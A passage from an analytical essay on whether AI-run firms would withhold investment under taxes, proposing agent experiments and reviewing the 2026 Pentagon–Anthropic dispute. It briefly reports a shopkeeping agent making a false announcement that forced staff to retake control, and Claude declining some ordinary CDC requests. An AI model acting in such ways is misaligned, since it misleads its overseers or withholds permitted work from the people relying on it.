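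Suppose pay is $10 an hour, *η* is 0, *ψ* is 0.125 and *δ* is 2. Ignoring the shared revenue, the worker's best choice is 40 hours without a tax and 30 hours with a 25 per cent tax. If *ψ* is 0, work is no burden, and the best choice is 100 hours at any tax below 100 per cent. The worker cuts hours only because time off has value, and a firm's outside option plays the same role.

The workers also receive advice on how to improve their scores. In one sample prompt, the worker is told that working less had lowered its score and that it should therefore work more. Some workers also have written personalities, such as an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. The results show that a language model can follow incentives when it has a clear score and guidance, but an AI system running a firm might have neither. The workers also have nothing to invest in, so the simulation cannot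 show whether they would hold back investment before a tax took effect.

### What the agents could not do with their money

The business trials have a similar gap. In the original Vending-Bench, money the model does not spend on stock earns nothing. Even a heavily taxed profit is better than that, so a high profits tax gives the model no reason to order less. If researchers had imposed a 60 per cent profits tax and orders had not fallen, they would have learned nothing about whether returns affect the model's decisions.

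Quitting is no better, because the $2 daily fee continues and would use up the starting $500 in 250 days. A human owner could close a shop, stop paying for it, and put the remaining money into something else.

The agents had also been told to make money. Opus 5's conduct shows that a model can pursue that goal aggressively, but it doesn't show that a model running a clinic or a power network would adopt the same goal. Project Vend shows that telling an agent to make a profit may not be enough to make it behave like an investor.

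People also kept the businesses going. After the shop lost money in the first phase, Anthropic gave it better tools and newer models, then let it expand before it could reliably make a profit. Anthropic's staff had to take back control after the shopkeeping agent announced that an employee had won an election to be the company's chief executive. An outside investor might have closed the shop, but Anthropic wanted to learn from it. In effect, the shop had a soft budget constraint, which gave it more room for error than a firm spending its own last $500 would have had.

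Newer tests use larger businesses, but that does not fix this problem. *AutoVend* (2026) lists benchmarks in which agents run an online store, a supermarket or up to four stores with a shared warehouse. It notes that most of them judge an agent mainly by its accumulated economic results, from which it is hard to tell why the agent did well or badly. Two agents could each finish the year with $5,000, even if one cut its orders as soon as it expected lower profits and the other ordered the same amount every week.

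### An experiment with an announced tax

A better experiment would give agents another use for their money and announce a tax before collecting it. For example, an agent could decide in each of three simulated years how much to invest in machines that each cost $100 and return $112 a year later. At the start of the second year, the agent would learn of a 60 per cent tax on all gains received from the third year onwards. Machines bought in the second year pay out in the third, so the tax would cut their return from 12 per cent to 4.8 per cent, even though none would have been collected when the agent bought them.

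The researchers would vary the return on the agent's savings and the agent's objective. In half of the runs, the agent could keep its money in an account that paid 5 per cent after tax, and in the other half the account would pay nothing. The objective would be net worth, output without a loss, or a fixed service. The table shows what the theory predicts if the agent cannot borrow.

| Objective and account | Year 1: no tax expected | Year 2: tax announced | Year 3: tax collected |
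|---|---|---|---|
| Net worth, account pays 5% | Invests | Stops investing | Still does not invest |
| Net worth, account pays nothing | Invests | Invests | Invests what the tax leaves it |
| Output without a loss, either account | Invests | Invests | Invests what the tax leaves it |
| Fixed service, either account | Invests what the service needs | Invests what the service needs | Invests what the service needs, if it can pay |

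If net-worth agents stopped investing in the second year only when the account paid 5 per cent, they would be acting like Block's investors. A fall in investment under both kinds of account would suggest that the agents had misunderstood the tax or had just reacted to the word "tax".

To check for that, some agents should receive an equally official notice of a change that doesn't affect returns, such as a new layout for the tax form. Others should lose the same amount of cash through an unexpected one-off charge, with no tax on future gains. The instructions should not hint at the right response, and nobody should rescue an agent that goes bankrupt. The notice should arrive among ordinary emails, so that agents have to spot it before they can anticipate its effects.

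Five runs per group would be too few. If average investment were 100 and individual runs typically differed from that average by about 40, researchers could reliably detect only a fall of about 70 or more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 20, they would need about 63 runs per group. They would also need to test several models, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 behaved so differently.

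A simpler version could use a vending machine and a tax on sales. If a drink costs $1.50 and sells for $2.15, a tax above about 30 per cent makes it sell at a loss, so the agent would do better to keep its cash, even if the cash earned nothing. The agent could raise its price, order less or carry on at a loss. If the tax was due to start in a month, an agent that looked ahead would run down its stock before then.

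Andon Labs could try something similar with real machines, since it already charges agents for physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven of these machines in the offices of several companies. If Andon Labs announced that this charge would double next month, an agent that acted on expected costs would have a reason to restock early, while one that responded only to its balance would carry on as usual until the first higher bill arrived.

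## Whether governments can compel, replace or fund AI-run production

If experiments like these showed that AI-run firms stop investing when a government announces a tax, the government could still keep the tax. It could order the firms to keep producing, turn to other producers, or pay for the missing investment itself. Governments have tried all three with human-owned firms, mostly in emergencies.

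### When investors lost their veto

Block had to reconcile his theory with the enormous growth of the state during the twentieth century, since investors dislike most extensions of the state, which tend to bring taxes and rules. In the essay that Jacobin reprinted, he argued that the big increases came during major wars, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction, when a fall in business confidence could no longer stop them.

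A government fighting a major war usually controls the movement of money across its borders, so it can worry less about foreign investors. Its weapons orders keep factories busy even if owners invest nothing themselves. Businesses also have to be careful, because disrupting the economy in wartime would look unpatriotic.

In a depression, investors have little left to withhold. Suppose private investment is normally 20 units a year, and a policy investors dislike would halve it. The policy would normally reduce investment by 10 units, but by only 2 in a depression that had already cut investment to 4. Unemployed voters would also be demanding that the government act.

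Franklin Roosevelt's presidency is Block's main example. Roosevelt could appoint Henry Morgenthau, a friend and neighbour, as Treasury secretary, a post that usually goes to someone from finance. He also took the United States off the gold standard. Block thinks this would normally have driven capital out of the country, but in 1933 investors had a very poor outside option because they knew of nowhere safer to send their money. The administration then passed laws that helped unions organise heavy industry and limited what Wall Street could do.

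Block applies the same reasoning to postwar reconstruction. After 1945, Britain nationalised its coal mines and railways, and France took over Renault and most of its electricity industry.

The veto returns as the economy recovers, because there is again investment to lose. Block expected business to campaign for a return to the old arrangements, and officials to keep mainly the reforms that had proved to suit business. Officials in these periods also did not know what would work. Block describes the Roosevelt administration as stumbling on some useful measures, and says full recovery came only when the country mobilised for the Second World War.

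A war would make it easier for a government to ignore investors, but it would also make the government need the output of AI-run production more. If AI systems ran the arms factories, officials could tax the factories' surplus with less fear than usual, but they would worry more about anything that might stop production.

### Paying for the investment

Wartime governments could disregard private investors partly because public orders had replaced private ones. A government could try the same in peacetime. Przeworski and Wallerstein considered this in their work on socialising capital, which means moving investment decisions from private owners to the public. Everyone's future income depends on how much of today's profit goes into new equipment, but under private ownership only the owners decide. If the public decided instead, voters could choose a lower return on capital without causing investment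 to fall.

The factory from the earlier examples costs $100 million and earns $8 million a year. Its owner will not build it at a tax above 37.5 per cent, so the treasury can collect at most $3 million a year from it. If the state borrows the $100 million at 4 per cent and builds the factory itself, it keeps $4 million a year after interest. Even if the state managed the factory slightly worse than the private owner, it would still get more than it could from the tax as long as the factory earned more than $7 million a year.

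The state also takes on the risk. If the factory earns only $2 million, the treasury loses $2 million that year, a loss the private owner would otherwise have borne. AI might narrow any gap in management quality between state and private firms, since a ministry could use the same model as a private company. It would not remove the soft budget constraint, because a firm's expectation of rescue depends on who would cover its losses, however good its manager is.

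The transition may cost more than running the factories. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and invests 20 of it, 15 privately and 5 publicly. The government announces that it will take over private industry in two years. In anticipation, owners cut their investment to 5 and send the other 10 abroad. To keep total investment at 20, the state has to triple its own, and people at home have to live on 70 instead of 80. In a 1985 book, Przeworski compared this kind of fall in living standards to a valley that a society must cross on the way to socialism, and he doubted that voters would keep supporting a government while their living standards were down.

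Almost no government could match the $725 billion that four American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026, and even a tenth of that would be more than $70 billion in a single year. A small country could more realistically pay for one data centre to keep its hospitals and tax office running.

The effect of public funding depends on the firm that receives it. A firm that invests everything it has and cannot borrow will turn a grant of 10 into about 10 of new equipment. A firm that maximises its net worth may invest the 10 abroad instead, so the state would have to attach conditions to the grant or own the equipment itself.

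### Dependence in the other direction

Firms also depend on governments. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, argues that scholars of domestic politics have focused on the state's need for capital and neglected firms' need for markets, which states regulate. In banking, his example, countries with larger financial sectors have had larger bank rescues relative to their economies, which shows how badly governments needed the banks. But the biggest banks in the American market make most of their money there, so they depend on American officials to leave them alone.

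Culpepper defines structural power as a set of mutual dependencies that vary across firms and states. Some governments can play companies off against each other. As an example of a state disciplining large financial firms, he cites Patrick Emmenegger's research on Switzerland's banking secrecy laws.

Access to a country's customers can be worth a lot to an AI-run firm. Suppose a firm sells $100 million of translations a year in one country and spends $60 million a year serving those customers. If its objective is to maximize its net worth, it will pay the government up to $40 million a year to keep selling there. Moving its headquarters abroad does not change this limit if the government can still block its sales. A firm whose objective is to serve customers in another country would have no reason to pay.

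An ownerless firm needs more from a state than customers.

| What the firm needs | What the state provides | Where else the firm could look |
|---|---|---|
| The power to own property, sign contracts and sue | Company law and a public register | Another state's register, if courts at home recognise it |
| Payment from customers who break their contracts | Courts | Private arbitration, or payment in advance |
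| Buyers | Permission to sell | Other countries |
| Computing power | Building permits for data centres and licences to import chips | Foreign data centres |
| Electricity | Grid connections and permits for power stations | Computing power in a country with electricity to spare |

Legal status matters especially to a firm without an owner. According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, a Delaware AIC could hold property, take on obligations and go to court in its own name, at the direction of its AI agent. Software without such a status cannot own a server or a bank account, so somebody else has to own them on its behalf and could take the money out. Ownerless firms of the kind Bayern describes therefore exist only as long as some state's law permits them. A government that disliked how they behaved could change that law to bring back owners, but it would then face owners who respond to changes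 in their returns.

Officials can hardly carry out a threat against a firm whose output the country badly needs, so their threats are more credible against firms that others could replace.

### Offers to firms that might leave

A firm that dislikes one government's terms may look for another government, and Argentina is already trying to attract firms. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that Milei promised unregulated AI and competitive taxes, along with his new type of company, in a Financial Times article in June 2026. Shareholders could also choose which corporate governance law applied to them, as long as the company disclosed who ultimately benefited from it.

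Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez present the same competition as a danger. They write that if the United States does not offer AI-run companies a responsible home, the activity "will migrate offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court". They also think a ban would probably fail, though both have a stake in the Delaware plan.

These statements show officials adjusting policy to keep or attract business before anyone has moved, much as Block would expect. But they hope to attract founders and investors. Limited liability protects people who have money outside the firm to lose, and low taxes appeal to whoever receives the profits. Milei compares his company form to the Dutch East India Company of 1602, which pooled the money of human shareholders. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez end by inviting companies that build AI agents to work with them. Neither government points to an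 AI-run firm that has left a country, or threatened to, on its own behalf.

For an ownerless company itself to put pressure on a government, it would have to change its country of registration after a tax rise without a founder or lender telling it to. Whether it did so would depend on its objective. A company set to maximise its net worth that owed $2 million a year in profits tax would pay $500,000 to register in a country with no such tax. A company set to supply power to a list of homes would have no reason to move until the tax threatened that supply.

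Many businesses would also do poorly on the anonymous infrastructure that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez fear. A firm beyond the reach of any court cannot sue a customer who does not pay. Fraudsters and firms that collect payment in advance might accept that, but a hospital would probably not buy record-keeping from a supplier it could not sue.

### What can move and what cannot

A company can change its registration in weeks and rent computing power in another country within days. A data centre takes years to build and needs a grid connection, which may not be available where taxes are low. Taxes based on where a company is registered are therefore the easiest to escape, and taxes on sales to local customers are the hardest.

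The suppliers behind the data centres can move even less. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each stage of AI production is, from minerals to finished models. The measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all market shares in per cent:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Ten equal firms give an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration. American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

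| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal producers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production, by country | About 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 10,000 | 1.0 |

An AI-run firm that loses one model company or cloud platform as a supplier can find others. It may have fewer options than the index suggests, since several of these suppliers could be subject to the same government. It has hardly any choice further up the supply chain, where a single company makes the machines needed to produce the newest chips.

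A few governments can therefore affect AI-run firms almost anywhere by controlling exports from these bottlenecks. Most governments control none of them, so it matters more to them that customers in their own countries cannot easily leave. Akimitsu notes that competition law helps little because the most concentrated stages are under foreign or state control, which leaves governments with export controls and subsidies for new producers.

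Taxing a bottleneck and closing it have different effects. Suppose a mineral makes up 1 per cent of the cost of a chip. Doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by 1 per cent, which chip makers would scarcely notice, but without the mineral they could not make the chip at all. Akimitsu concludes that the danger is losing the input. A government that hosts such a bottleneck could therefore tax it quite heavily with little effect on customers, although the supplier might still put its next plant in another country.

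Over a longer period, more can move than the table suggests. Akimitsu finds that mineral deposits are less geographically concentrated than refining. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of aluminium ore, which is common. One country dominates gallium production because it built the capacity, and others could do the same if they were willing to pay for it. Public investment could replace a supplier here too, but the state would again have to spend the money long before it needed the output.

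### A supplier that refused its government

In 2026 the US government fell out with Anthropic and responded in part by trying to replace the company and threatening to compel it. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

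On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He told its executives that he had many other suppliers. If they refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

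Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Department of Defense six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. Several agencies blocked Claude within days.

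The department eventually used two statutes to justify the label, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it, denied it a fair process, and gone beyond what the statute allowed. But she stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

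The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the other statute and in April refused to suspend the label. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference with the department's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". Block's point that war strengthens officials against business seems to apply in court as well.

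On 25 September the same court upheld the label, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The 2–1 majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to prevent uses the department considered necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law's application depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly. The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own work, including work done by contractors, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

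The dispute continues. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

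### What the refusal shows about dependence

Anthropic refused on grounds that no measure of expected profit would have predicted. It expected the government's measures to cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. A lower profits tax would not have changed its answer. People at an investor-owned company made the decision, and no AI system refused anything in this dispute.

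A 2025 incident comes closer to software withholding its work. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. The government did not have to concede anything to the model, because the model's suppliers were willing to adjust it.

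The Department of Defense made no concession to Anthropic either, partly because other suppliers could do much of the work. But it needed up to six months to remove Claude, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government also still wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. By April, agencies were discussing how to use it, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency was already deploying it.

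The refusal did less damage than it might have because the department had a Claude model installed on its own systems, where the model does not change and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Anthropic could withhold later models, but the department could keep using the one it had. A government that rents a model on the supplier's computers lacks this protection. Keeping a working copy is therefore a cheap way to guard against a sudden cutoff, although the copy will fall behind newer models.

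Governments can also compel existing production more easily than new development. A government could order a company to hand over a finished model, but it would be much harder to make unwilling engineers train a good new one without building in the restrictions the government objected to. The appeals court's majority thought the department had reason to fear something close to this. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether that law could have removed Anthropic's restrictions.

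Punishing a supplier also harms others. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors had lost contracts and had to rework products that relied on Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, as did investors. In court, government lawyers described a narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department. If other companies concluded that a dispute over terms could ruin them, they might invest less in serving the government, which would be a loss of business confidence in Block's sense. Anthropic's own case shows no sign of this yet. Government lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen, although Lin attributed its continued business to her order suspending the measures.

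An ownerless AI-run firm would in some respects be easier for a state to seize than an ordinary company. When a state seizes an ordinary company, experienced staff can resign and take their skills with them. An AI-run firm's skills are in its software, which stays with the computers if the firm owns both. No shareholders would lose savings, so the seizure should alarm investors less, though lenders would worry about repayment. But the state would also acquire the firm's objective. If the software kept rejecting projects that returned less than 5 per cent after tax, officials would need engineers who could change that instruction before they got the factories they wanted.
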